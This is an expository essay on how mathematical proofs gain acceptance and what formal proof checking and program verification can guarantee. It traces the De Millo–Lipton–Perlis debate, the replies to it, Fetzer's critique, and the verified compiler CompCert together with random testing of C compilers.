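# How proofs come to be accepted: social process, mechanical checking and the oversight of AI work

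## What does it mean for a mathematical proof to be accepted?

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement follows from others that mathematicians already hold to be true, and ultimately from a short list of axioms, which they assume without proof. For about a century the usual list has been Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, most often with the axiom of choice. A proof in principle settles a question for good, but a theorem contributes to mathematics only once other mathematicians rely on it. A community accepts a result when it treats the result as established and builds on it.

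The mathematician Mel Nathanson says that a community comes to accept a proof by checking it line by line, and the number theorist Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, takes him to speak for many. This answer draws on a view of mathematics that Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert worked out early in the twentieth century, in which every theorem follows from axioms by small steps, each allowed by one of a few fixed rules. Russell and Alfred North Whitehead carried out part of this programme in *Principia Mathematica*. Three computer scientists, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that the book showed ordinary proofs could be reduced to formal steps, but that its three volumes on elementary arithmetic also showed working mathematicians would not do this. They held that a social process decides whether mathematicians trust a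 theorem, and they expected program verification (proving, usually with a machine's help, that a program meets its specification) to fail because it lacked such a process. Since then, software has become able to check formal proofs of research mathematics, and AI systems have begun to write proofs, so the question of how people come to trust a proof now covers new cases.

### One theorem, proved twice

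The sum of two odd numbers is even. A textbook might prove it like this:

> Let m and n be odd. Then m = 2a + 1 and n = 2b + 1 for some whole numbers a and b, so m + n = 2a + 2b + 2 = 2(a + b + 1), which is even.

That is an informal proof, an argument in ordinary mathematical prose that leaves routine steps to a competent reader. A formal proof uses a fixed logical language in which every step follows a stated rule, so that a program can check it. The first job is to put the theorem itself into that language. Peano Lab, a small system for elementary arithmetic with students in mind, keeps this theorem in its library under the name *odd_add_odd*. In standard symbols it reads:

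$$\forall m\,\forall n\;\big[\exists a\,(m=2a+1)\;\to\;\big(\exists b\,(n=2b+1)\;\to\;\exists c\,(m+n=2c)\big)\big]$$

Definitions now replace the words "odd" and "even". The proof then takes ten steps, which in English are roughly as follows.

1. Take any number m.
2. Take any number n.
3. Assume that m is odd, that is, that some a satisfies m = 2a + 1.
4. Assume the same of n, with some b.
5. Call the number that step 3 provides x, so that m = 2x + 1.
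6. Call the number that step 4 provides y, so that n = 2y + 1.
7. Offer x + y + 1 as the c that the conclusion requires. It remains to show that m + n = 2(x + y + 1).
8. Replace m by 2x + 1.
9. Replace n by 2y + 1.
10. Simplify, using the distributive, associative and commutative laws.

Step 10 is really a bundle. With each law named, one route through it is:

$$\begin{aligned}(2x+1)+(2y+1) &= 2x+(1+(2y+1)) && \text{associativity}\\ &= 2x+((2y+1)+1) && \text{commutativity}\\ &= 2x+(2y+(1+1)) && \text{associativity}\\ &= (2x+2y)+(1+1) && \text{associativity}\\ &= (2x+2y)+2\cdot 1 && \text{since } 1+1=2\cdot 1\\ &= 2(x+y)+2\cdot 1 && \text{distributivity}\\ &= 2((x+y)+1) && \text{distributivity}\end{aligned}$$

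The textbook version gets by with two equals signs.

The ten lines are instructions called tactics. Software carries them out and assembles a certificate, a tree in which every node names one rule of logic or arithmetic. A separate small program, the kernel, then checks the tree and decides whether to accept the proof. Steps 3 and 4, for instance, each produce a node for an implication, "if A then B". According to Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, the kernel accepts such a node only when the part of the tree beneath it proves B with A added to the assumptions. The kernel also compares the conclusion with the formula the user set out to prove, and none of these checks requires knowing what an odd number is.

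A reader of the informal version recognises 2a + 1 as what "odd" means, runs through the algebra in her head or decides that she need not, and may notice why the result is true: an odd number of objects falls into pairs with one left over, and two leftovers make a pair. She could then explain the proof to a child or adapt it to three odd numbers. Granville quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales on how much ordinary proofs leave out and how much context they assume, and adds that a reader asks "Why?" only a reasonable number of times before she is satisfied. Aberdein and Ashton (2023), in *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice*, point out that a formal derivation is either correct or, strictly, not a derivation at all, whereas one can describe an informal proof step by step whether or not it succeeds. People naturally speak of a flawed proof that contains a good idea.

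### What goes into a machine check

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Like Peano Lab, but on a far larger scale, Lean separates the tactics that produce certificates from a minimal kernel that only checks them, so a bug in a tactic cannot let a false theorem through. The principle goes back to Nicolaas de Bruijn, who wanted formal proofs to be checkable by a program small enough for a person to inspect; Peano Lab's checker is 234 lines long.

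Formalization is the translation of an informal statement or proof into the language of a proof assistant, and it can be slow. The mathematician Terence Tao first tried it in October 2023, on a ten-page proof of his own. Hartnett, in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, reports that Tao hoped to finish in a week and took nearly a month. The hard parts were easy to formalize, but obvious steps delayed him. He had to find a library lemma to justify that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, and his code kept failing because he had not specified whether a given "3" was a natural number, an integer or a real number. Once somebody has done this work, though, others can reuse it. When a user of Lean's chat forum asked about elementary proofs of this kind, Ruben Van de Velde, in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), stated the odd-number theorem in Lean and had the system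 search for a proof. It found an existing lemma that proved the theorem in one line.

The specification is the precise statement of what a formalized theorem or program is supposed to say or do, and the kernel cannot check that it matches what was intended. If someone had mistakenly typed 2a + 2 and 2b + 2 in the formula above, the proof would still go through with x + y + 2 in step 7, and the kernel would certify a true theorem about positive even numbers under the name *odd_add_odd*. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. Only a person who reads the formula can answer the second question.

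The trusted base of a machine-checked result is everything that must be right for the result to mean what it is claimed to mean. It includes the kernel, the hardware, the specification, the assumptions and sometimes a compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run. Its contents depend on what one wants to trust. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, someone who relies on a Lean proof need not trust Lean's compiler, since the kernel checks the proof directly, but someone who runs a compiled Lean program must. No proof assistant eliminates the trusted base. Peano Lab's developers, for example, have no machine-checked proof that their checker is correct.

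### From seminar to textbook

Most theorems are never checked by a kernel. De Millo and colleagues describe a proof as starting in conversation. The mathematician who finds one rushes to tell a colleague, explains it at a blackboard, and presents it at a seminar in place of the planned topic. A wise author reconsiders if friends find the proof dull or unconvincing, and circulates a draft if they like it. That draft is now a preprint, a paper made public before any journal has judged it.

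The journal then asks an expert referee, who is usually anonymous, to read the paper. Granville, who has refereed and edited a good deal, says that referees ask whether the result is new and interesting as well as whether it is right. They look hardest at the places where the argument departs from familiar ones, and they often pass over standard steps. He describes spending weeks on a 104-page paper in his own field without feeling that he had to check every detail. Publication therefore means that someone has made a serious effort to find mistakes, but the author remains responsible for correctness.

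Granville says many important errors are discovered at the next stage, when people use the theorem. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim circulated a preprint on small gaps between prime numbers. They had written out the new part in detail but only sketched some technical lemmas that resembled known ones. The work was soon widely admired. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan pushed the method further and found that it gave infinitely many gaps of at most 16, which is close to the famous conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. This seemed too good to be true, so they traced their steps back to one of the sketched lemmas and found a counterexample to it. Goldston and Yildirim, with Janos Pintz, later produced a correct version.

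When a result survives use, mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalise it and find new proofs of it. De Millo and colleagues count more than fifty proofs of Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity. Eventually the theorem enters the textbooks, and few people return to the original paper. Hardly anyone understood forcing, a technique in set theory, when Paul Cohen introduced it in the 1960s, but by 1979 graduate students learned it routinely. Most results are never absorbed this widely. De Millo and colleagues' 1979 paper cites Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, only a tiny fraction of which came to be believed by any sizable group.

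Formalization sometimes begins partway through a proof's acceptance. On November 9, 2023, Tao and three co-authors posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a statement about sets of numbers with unusually few distinct sums. Four days later Tao invited volunteers to formalize it in Lean. By November 28, according to Hartnett, the project was close to completion and Tao was looking for tasks to give the volunteers.

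### Three claims in one phrase

"Proof is a social process" can be a description of how proofs come to be accepted, a claim about evidence, or a claim about the nature of proof and truth. Much of the disagreement over the phrase comes from switching between these meanings.

Taken as a description, the social account of proof is that belief in theorems spreads through talk, reading, use and teaching. The story of a proof's path from corridor to textbook is a description of this kind, and anybody can test it by watching mathematicians. One objection is that the belief outlasts the society, since people still believe Pythagoras's theorem although the Greek states are gone. *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* (2014) replies that expert discussion went on in Plato's Academy much as it does in a modern department, and that its results usually outlive the institutions that housed it. That seems right,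 and few people would dispute the description anyway.

The stronger, evidential claim is that surviving this process is a good reason to believe a theorem, and for most theorems the main reason anyone has. The topologist William Thurston defended something like it in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He conceded that people are poor at checking the formal correctness of proofs, but said they are good at sensing where a proof is weak, and he thought the community's working standard of validity more reliable than formal documents. Whether he was right depends on how reliably the process catches errors. That is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a lemma that hundreds of people use and one that nobody has read since it was refereed.

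The constitutive claim holds, in its milder form, that agreement makes an argument a proof and, in its bolder form, that agreement makes a theorem true. Granville quotes Akshay Venkatesh, who defines a proof by the uniform agreement it should induce, and Silvia De Toffoli, for whom the criteria for an acceptable proof belong to a particular community at a particular time. De Toffoli also requires a proof to be a correct deductive argument, and agreement alone cannot make an argument correct. De Millo and colleagues emphasize social process but do not make the bolder claim. They write that when a community settles on a theorem, it takes the theorem to be true in the classical sense, meaning that a formal deduction exists in principle even if nobody writes it down.

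In one episode from number theory, the description holds but the constitutive claim fails. In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald, a former student of Helmut Hasse, published a general existence theorem in a leading German journal. One consequence is that a whole number is an nth power if, for all but finitely many primes p, it leaves the same remainder on division by p as some nth power does. George Whaples published a simpler proof of Grunwald's theorem in 1942. Roquette (2005) recounts in *The Brauer-Hasse-Noether theorem* that in 1948 Bill Mills, a student of Emil Artin's, gave a talk on the new proof in Artin's Princeton seminar. Some days later Shianghao Wang, a member of the seminar, came to Artin's office with a counterexample to a lemma, and an hour or two after that he had a counterexample to the theorem. John Tate, then a student, recalled their astonishment that "a famous theorem with two published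 proofs" could be wrong.

The consequence fails for the number 16 and n = 8, and the reader can check it. Since 1 to the eighth power is 1 and 2 to the eighth is 256, 16 is no eighth power. But

$$x^8-16=(x^2-2)(x^2+2)(x^2-2x+2)(x^2+2x+2).$$

For every odd prime p, some eighth power leaves the same remainder as 16 on division by p. The proof uses the factorization x⁸ − 16 = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)((x − 1)² + 1)((x + 1)² + 1). At least one of 2, −2 and −1 is a square modulo p, because −2 is the product of −1 and 2, and the product of two non-squares is a square. If 2 or −2 is a square, some x makes the first or second factor divisible by p. If −1 is a square, say t², then x = 1 + t makes the third factor divisible by p.

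Acceptance does not make a theorem true. Grunwald's theorem was published in a journal, proved a second time and presented in a seminar. Mathematicians accepted it until the spring of 1948 and had rejected it by the summer, but the factorization that refutes it was as valid in 1933 as it is now. Acceptance does not make an argument a proof either. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours suffice for any map, and it was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. The theorem is true, as mathematicians later established with the help of computers, but Kempe's argument did not prove it. If an argument were a proof for as long as people accepted it, Grunwald's argument would have been a proof of something false, and a proof would no longer guarantee its theorem.

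The Grunwald case is mixed evidence for the evidential claim. An error in Grunwald's thesis, a lemma that overlooked the special behaviour of the prime 2, went unnoticed for fifteen years, through two published proofs and a seminar talk. A member of that seminar then found it within days of the talk. The error did little harm. The theorem can fail only when n is divisible by 8. Hasse's joint theorem with Richard Brauer and Emmy Noether had relied on Grunwald's, but by 1950 Hasse had shown that the weaker statement he needed was true.

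## Why did De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expect program verification to fail?

Most programmers gain confidence in a program by testing it, but a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. In the 1960s, some computer scientists began to want stronger assurance. According to the American Scientist review of *Mechanizing Proof*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of the subject, John McCarthy and Edsger Dijkstra campaigned strenuously for a mathematical approach to programming, and program verification became a major research topic. McCarthy (1978), in *Expanding the Role of Verification in Computer Science Education*, called it a "continuing disgrace" that people still debugged programs. He wrote that they should instead prove that a program meets its specification and have a computer check the proof.

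The usual method of verification attaches statements called assertions to points in the program. An entry assertion states what must be true when the program starts, and an exit assertion states what will be true when it ends. Others in between describe the program's state on each pass through a loop. One then proves, for each stretch of code between assertions, that if the assertion before it holds, the one after it will hold too. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces the method to small proofs by Alan Turing and John von Neumann, and credits Floyd with the general form in 1967.

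De Millo, Lipton and Perlis attacked this programme in two versions of a paper, the first presented at a conference in January 1977 and the second, rewritten, published in the journal *Communications of the ACM* in May 1979. In both, they predicted that verification would fail to raise anyone's confidence in software. At the end of the 1977 version, they still hoped that programmers might bring verifications under the social mechanisms that serve mathematics, for instance by proving things about general structures that many people reuse. By 1979 they had concluded that no community of readers could form around verifications at all.

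### The argument, premise by premise

The authors never set out their case as a list, but it comes to this:

1. Mathematicians believe a theorem because its proof survives reading, retelling, generalization and use, and hardly ever because somebody has derived it formally.
2. People spend that effort only on results that are simple and interesting, so most published theorems never receive it.
3. Verifications are long, shallow and specific to one program.
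4. Nobody will therefore read them, retell them or reuse them.
5. A verification that nobody reads gives nobody a good reason to trust the program.

So verification will not do for software what proof does for mathematics.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis describe a dispute over a homotopy group, an algebraic object that records the different ways of mapping a sphere into a space. An American team and a Japanese team announced contradictory results about the same group. Both proofs involved long symbolic and numerical calculations, so the teams exchanged them. Each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's proof, but neither could. A third team then produced a new proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese team went back to reconsider. In the 1977 version of the paper, De Millo and colleagues add that one of the Americans was so unsettled that he gave up mathematics.

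De Millo, Lipton and Perlis conclude that a proof by itself does little to raise confidence in a theorem. But the episode is awkward for them, because expert and highly motivated readers had failed to find an error that was certainly there, and opinion moved only after a third calculation. A program that checked every step would have shown which of the two teams had gone wrong.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis support their second premise with Ulam's estimate of how many theorems appear each year. Nobody can study that many, and they think mathematicians choose by simplicity. An important theorem tends to have the form "every A is a B", and seldom needs half a page of conditions and exceptions. This explains why a few results get close scrutiny, but it also makes the ordinary theorem in a specialist journal, with one referee and a handful of readers, look rather like an unread verification. De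 Millo and colleagues seem willing to accept this, since they write that a proof by itself is nothing until the community has worked on it. But a referee who has spent weeks looking for mistakes has surely given the rest of us some reason to believe the result.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis illustrate how unpleasant verifications are by printing a formula, full of nested sets and exponents, that someone had to prove in order to verify a fast Fourier transform, a standard routine in signal processing. They imagine a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line verification. They say such proofs are shallow as well as long, because they consist of substitutions and simple algebra and contain no idea that a reader could use elsewhere. In the 1977 version, they also tell a story about Jim Morris, who put a fast new method of searching text into an editor at Berkeley and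 proved it correct. A systems programmer who did not understand the method replaced it with a slower one.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis joke that anyone who ran into the hall to announce his latest verification would soon become a social pariah. In November 1979 the journal printed eleven letters about the paper. Pomerantz and Glazer, in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, led the praise, and only two correspondents, Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer, defended verification. Maurer had done more or less what the joke describes. A colleague could not see how to prove that an 11-line program for sorting 100 numbers always stops. The program compares the number in position I with the next one. If they are in order, it moves forward a place. If not, it swaps them and moves back a place, or forward if it is already at the start. It stops when I reaches 100.

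Since I wanders up and down, its value does not show that the program is getting anywhere. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he saw that one should count U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order, and he drove back to say so. The quantity that works is

$$2U - I + 99.$$

A forward step without a swap lowers the quantity by 1. A swap reduces U by 1, which lowers the quantity by 2. The program then either steps backward, which adds 1, or, if it is at the start, steps forward, which subtracts 1 more. So the quantity falls by 1 or 3 each time. It can never be negative, because I is at most 99 whenever the program makes a comparison. A whole number cannot keep falling without becoming negative, so the program stops.

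De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that Maurer had supported their argument. He could mull over the sorting program because it was compact, clean and interesting, and they doubted that he would do the same for a report-writing program inside an accounting package. Both sides therefore agreed that people read proofs about algorithms, meaning general methods of computing something, but disagreed about whether this was evidence about the software that companies run.

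### Does a mechanical check need readers?

The first four premises are about what people do, while the fifth is about what they have reason to believe. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis give very little argument for this step. They write that unless people can read, understand and refine verifications, "the verifications are worthless", and that one either believes them blindly or not at all.

An editor's introduction to a reprint of the paper by De Millo and colleagues defends part of this step. It answers the objection that almost anything can convince people, given enough propaganda or prejudice, by saying that conviction in mathematics comes from a highly evolved process that leaves little to chance and weeds out bad proofs. If that is right, surviving the process is a reason to believe a theorem. But the argument against verification works only if it is the sole reason, and that does not follow.

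De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also accept other reasons for trust. They approve of programmers' use of the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which did better in trials than its predecessor and was used for years before anyone proved that it was better. They also say that we trust the theorems of fluid mechanics partly because aeroplanes fly. A verifier could earn trust in the same way if the programs it passed kept meeting their specifications.

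Maurer wrote that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces; people trust the compiler instead, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers as much. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) point out in *Social processes, program verification and all that* that people once doubted compilers too. Grace Hopper recalled that when she had one running in 1952, nobody would touch it.

People still need a reason to trust the checker. Harvey Abramson, who sided with De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, asked in his letter whether the verifier would need a second verifier to check it, and the second a third. De Bruijn's small kernel stops this regress, because people can read it closely instead of reading the thousands of proofs it checks. Their trust still depends on a social process, but that process examines a single short program that many users have an interest in getting right.

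De Millo and colleagues also doubted that anyone could build an automatic verifier. They cited Albert Meyer's result that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits, even in quite simple theories, would fill the observable universe. But that result applies to a machine that must decide any formula it is given, whereas a proof checker has the far easier job of checking a proof that somebody has already supplied. Maurer similarly replied that being unable to prove every correct program correct is no reason to give up on proving any of them correct.

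They also worried about the length of formal proofs. One theoretician had estimated that a formal proof of a conjecture of Ramanujan's would take 2,000 pages, even if it started from set theory and elementary analysis. Maurer answered that a formal proof may cite known theorems, and would then be perhaps ten or a hundred times as long as the informal one. He also calculated that a computer of the day could check all of *Principia Mathematica* in about an hour and fifty minutes, assuming 35 lines on each of its 1,907 pages, 100,000 instructions per line and a million instructions per second.

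The authors had an analogy of their own between mathematics and programming, in which a theorem corresponds to a specification and a proof corresponds to a program. Asperti and colleagues remark that this was already, in a slightly different form, the leading idea in machine-checked proof. One only has to replace "specification" with "type". A type tells a compiler what kind of thing a piece of data is, such as a whole number or a list. A sufficiently expressive type can also state what a program must achieve:

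$$\forall x{:}A.\;\{\,y{:}B \mid R(x,y)\,\}$$

This is the type of a program that takes any x of type A and returns a y of type B related to x by R. Writing such a program proves that a suitable y always exists, and checking the proof means checking that the program has this type. Compilers routinely do a simpler version of this check. A compiler checks a program's types without running it, and similarly a proof checker does not unfold every lemma back to the axioms.

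Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, expressed mixed feelings about the paper but stood by the claim that a proof must explain why something is true as well as establish that it is. A mechanical check does not supply an explanation. Explanations matter a great deal to mathematicians, who want to use the ideas in a proof to prove other things. They matter less to the owner of a payroll system, who wants the right people to be paid the right amounts and does not expect to learn anything from the proof.

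### Continuity, change and specification

In the abstract of their 1979 paper, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis name three practical obstacles to verification: the absence of continuity, the inevitability of change, and the complexity of specifications. These obstacles matter even if nobody needs to read a verification.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis rejected the assumption, which they called continuity, that success with small programs will carry over to large ones. Defenders of verification argued that large systems consist of small algorithms, so the proof for a system would be the sum of many small, attractive proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that more than half the code in a production system deals with user interfaces and error messages, and that changing a single line can ruin a program in ways nobody predicts. A proof about one program therefore proves nothing about another, even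 one that differs by a line.

Maurer thought this one of the most important fallacies in the paper. Careless changes can break a program, but a programmer who changes a verified program carefully can keep most of the proof. Suppose a payroll program calls a sorting routine. The proof of the payroll program uses only the routine's exit assertion, that it returns the same list in order. A programmer who swaps in a faster routine has to prove only that the new routine satisfies that assertion. Each part has its own proof, so a main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs. Maurer admitted that this works best when the parts of a program communicate in simple ways, and that some features of programming languages made the proof methods doubtful.

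De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had a stronger argument about change, because specifications of real systems vary "daily or hourly". Richard Hill, a sympathetic correspondent, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations that spent 48 percent of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing existing software. Of that time, 60 percent went on improvements for users, documentation and efficiency. Only 17 percent, or about 8 percent of all staff hours, went on emergency fixes and routine debugging. These figures leave out any debugging that verification might save before release, but they suggest that the kind of errors it prevents accounted for a modest share of the work. Maurer himself offered to verify a two-page program for printing cheques for about $10,000 and conceded that this made no economic sense. According to Times Higher Education's *Tale of leaky data, bugs and spooks*, another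 review of MacKenzie's book, formally verified systems later suffered significant delays and costs, and fell out of favour.

The third obstacle, which has held up best, is that a customer's requirements are informal and a program is formal. Somebody must translate one into the other, and no formal proof can cover that translation. Specifications can also be enormous. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis report that the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates, with different ones for uphill and downhill. Joshua Turner, another correspondent, noted that a specification a computer can read is itself a kind of program, about as long as the one it describes and as likely to contain mistakes. A verifier can therefore show only that the program matches its specification.

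De Millo and colleagues feared that the word "VERIFIED" would hide all this. They called the danger the Titanic effect, meaning that the more firmly designers believe a system cannot fail, the worse its failures are. Their example came from notes on Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected users to verify every program.

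Maurer accepted the main point. Correctness has a formal half, whether the program meets its specification, and an informal half, whether the specification is what the users wanted. He thought neither half was valid without the other, and he expected verified programs to fail by doing exactly what their specifications required, such as posting a cheque for $0.00. The risk of a wrong specification is a strong objection to promises of perfect software, but it does not favour testing over proof, because a tester also has to know the right answer. In 2019 Lipton was still asking who proves that the specification is correct, and he and De Millo wrote about verification again in 2026.

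### Dijkstra and Lamport

Dijkstra replied to the 1977 version in a short, angry note, *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He agreed that communication between mathematicians is essential to mathematics, but denied that verifications are long, ugly and unread. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave an example that implied 66 lines of proof for each line of program, which he called a caricature. He also asked how they knew that nobody communicated such proofs, when researchers in the field were busy exchanging them. He said it is the mathematician's job to arrange an argument so that it avoids needless formal manipulation, and that a good formal treatment is then the most concise way to convey understanding.

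Dijkstra attacked the claims about length and readership but did not dispute the idea that proofs need readers. His reply works for the small, elegant programs he liked to derive. He did not name a large system that anyone had verified, and in 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could still write that none existed.

Lamport noticed that the journal issue containing the 1979 paper also printed the journal's policy on publishing algorithms. The policy specified acceptable dialects of Fortran and where to indent the code, but did not require any demonstration that an algorithm worked. Lamport compared programmers who only test their programs with geometers before Euclid, who could only try a theorem on some diagrams. Since Floyd, he said, a program without an argument for its correctness is a conjecture. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had recommended the standard of correctness that mathematicians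 apply to their proofs. Lamport accepted this standard, but replied that mathematicians have to convince one another and do not do it with a selection of test cases.

Lamport's argument disputes the paper's conclusion but none of its premises about mathematics. If human, fallible persuasion is good enough for theorems, programmers should have to offer some. His other remark, that a general election does not decide whether a theorem is correct, does not apply to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who thought that an accepted theorem is true in the ordinary sense. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explained that he had meant it as a plea to change the policy, and that the journal had printed it as a rebuttal. He found excellent observations in their paper, but objected that it framed the debate as sensible engineering without verification against the hopes of verification's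 most naive supporters, of whom he admitted there were quite a few.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis responded by accusing Lamport and Maurer of failing to distinguish algorithms from programs, and added that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as ad hoc testing. That was a fair challenge in 1979, and only experience with verified compilers and operating systems could answer it.

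MacKenzie's *Proof and the computer* (1996) suggests one reason why the two sides talked past each other. MacKenzie found two conceptions of proof among people who verify computer systems, formal proof, which has the authority of logic, and rigorous argument, which has the authority of mathematics. The complaint that nobody will read a verification is aimed at formal proofs thousands of lines long, so it hardly applied to Dijkstra and Lamport, who were defending arguments that a colleague could follow. Maurer was defending the long formal proofs, and he had to explain why those could do without readers.

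### Fetzer's argument about machines

The philosopher James Fetzer reached a similar conclusion in 1988, though Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, thinks Fetzer largely set aside the 1979 arguments and replaced them with his own. Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which are causal models of those structures. One can prove things about an algorithm, but a program runs on a physical machine, and what the machine will do is an empirical question. Fetzer therefore held that verification could not, even in theory, be a "completely reliable" way to guarantee how a program performs.

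For example, a proof may show that an algorithm returns the sum of any two whole numbers. But whether a particular computer will display that sum also depends on its chips and power supply, which a proof about the algorithm does not cover.

Fetzer's argument relied on none of the 1979 premises. It would apply equally to a three-line verification that every programmer had read and accepted, so if it is sound, the social process cannot make verification succeed. Maurer anticipated part of the argument in 1979, when he wrote that a proof about a program in a high-level language is incomplete without a further proof about the machine code in its actual environment. That further proof would bring verification closer to the hardware but would still not cover the hardware itself.

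Fetzer's critics mostly disputed his account of what verifiers were trying to achieve. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a joint letter to the journal, they protested that he had wrongly described the goal as an absolute guarantee. Engineers routinely reason about physical things through abstract ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* notes that computing is not unusual in this. The equations for a bridge also differ from the bridge itself, but few people conclude that the equations are useless. Fetzer's objection applies equally to testing, since a program that has passed its tests still runs on fallible hardware. Even so, a proof can remove one large source of failure, mistakes in the program's logic, though others remain.

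Fetzer's thesis is therefore true as long as it includes the word "completely", and few careful verifiers would have denied it in that form. But he has given no reason to think that a proof cannot make a program more trustworthy. Daylight, a historian of computing, complains that computer scientists ridiculed Fetzer when they should have read him, and anyone who had promised certainty did need to hear the argument. Fetzer later wrote in an online discussion that he had always held that program verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics, which is close to what his critics claimed for it.

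## What did verified compilers and operating-system kernels show?

In 1979 De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could write that nobody had verified a working system. By 2009 Xavier Leroy and his colleagues in France had proved the correctness of CompCert, a C compiler, and a group in Australia had done the same for seL4, the core of an operating system. Both proofs are machine-checked and run to tens of thousands of lines or more, so probably few people have read either in full. If the 1979 argument is right, these proofs should have given nobody a reason to trust the programs.

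### What it means for a compiler to be correct

A proof about a program usually concerns its source code, the text a programmer writes, so a compiler bug can produce a program that lacks the proved property without anyone noticing. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy describes the compiler as a possible weak link for this reason. CompCert, the compiler presented in the paper, translates a large subset of C into assembly code, a readable form of machine code. Its target is the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics.

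Leroy wanted to prove that the compiled program behaves as the source program does. He writes S ⇓ B when program S can run with observable behaviour B. B includes every input and output, and whether the program stops, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array.

One might require the source S and the compiled program C to have exactly the same behaviours, but this asks too much. The C language lets a compiler choose the order in which it evaluates the parts of an expression, so the compiled program may have fewer possible behaviours than the source. And if the source divides by zero but never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, so that the compiled program runs normally where the source would have gone wrong. Leroy therefore requires only that

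$$S \text{ safe}\;\Rightarrow\;\forall B\,\big(C \Downarrow B \;\Rightarrow\; S \Downarrow B\big),$$

where "safe" means that S can never go wrong. Anything the compiled program does must then be something the source program could have done. For deterministic languages like CompCert's, this reduces to a simpler condition, which Leroy proves for every program that CompCert manages to compile. He guarantees nothing about source programs that go wrong, or about how many programs the compiler will accept. As he points out, a compiler that rejected everything would count as verified, although it would be useless.

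The proof follows the structure of the compiler, which works in 14 passes through 8 intermediate languages. Leroy defines precisely what programs in each language do and proves separately that each pass preserves behaviour. Two behaviour-preserving passes run in sequence also preserve behaviour, so the separate proofs combine into a proof for the whole chain.

To verify a single pass, Leroy defines a relation between the states of the program before and after translation. He then shows that whenever the original program takes a step, the translated one can take steps with the same input and output that bring the two back into the relation. Most of the thought goes into choosing the relation. One pass decides which variables will share the processor's few registers, the small, fast slots that hold numbers. If a program computes a = x + 1, then b = 2a, and never uses a again, the compiler can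 put a and b in the same register. When x is 4, the original program ends with a = 5 and b = 10, while the compiled one has only the 10. A relation that required every variable to match its register would fail here, so Leroy requires a match only for variables that the program may still read.

Choosing which variables share a register is hard, and the best methods are difficult to prove correct. CompCert uses an unverified program to propose an answer and a small verified program to check that variables needing separate registers have them. If the check fails, compilation stops. De Bruijn's kernel is likewise a small program that checks the output of programs that need not be trusted.

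Leroy listed what a user must still trust: the formal definitions of C and PowerPC assembly, the unverified parts of the compiler (such as the parser), the software that turned the verified code into a running program, and the proof assistant, Coq, now called Rocq. He thought the proof assistant was the least concern. He considered the language definitions the most delicate, because no proof can show that a definition of C matches what programmers mean by C, and he recommended checking them through expert review and testing.

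### Random programs against real compilers

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had complained that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as testing. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) supplied some in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, although they were mainly interested in ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the majority, they suspected a bug in that compiler.

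This works only if each test program has a single correct output. The C standard leaves the meaning of many programs open, listing 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, and most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines comes from avoiding them. In principle every compiler could make the same mistake, but the team never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

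Over three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to block a release. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

One CompCert bug affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. In C, `1 && x` is always 0 or 1, so the expression should equal 1, but the code CompCert generated returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in unverified code at the front of the compiler. Two more arose from the formal definition of PowerPC assembly, which put no limit on the size of a number that has to fit into a 16-bit field. CompCert could therefore produce an impossible instruction, which the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected. Leroy had listed both the unverified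 front end and the language definitions among the things to trust.

By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could not find a wrong-code error. They found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part of a compiler that rewrites a program to make it faster, while 124 of the 281 bugs they found in GCC and LLVM were in the middle end.

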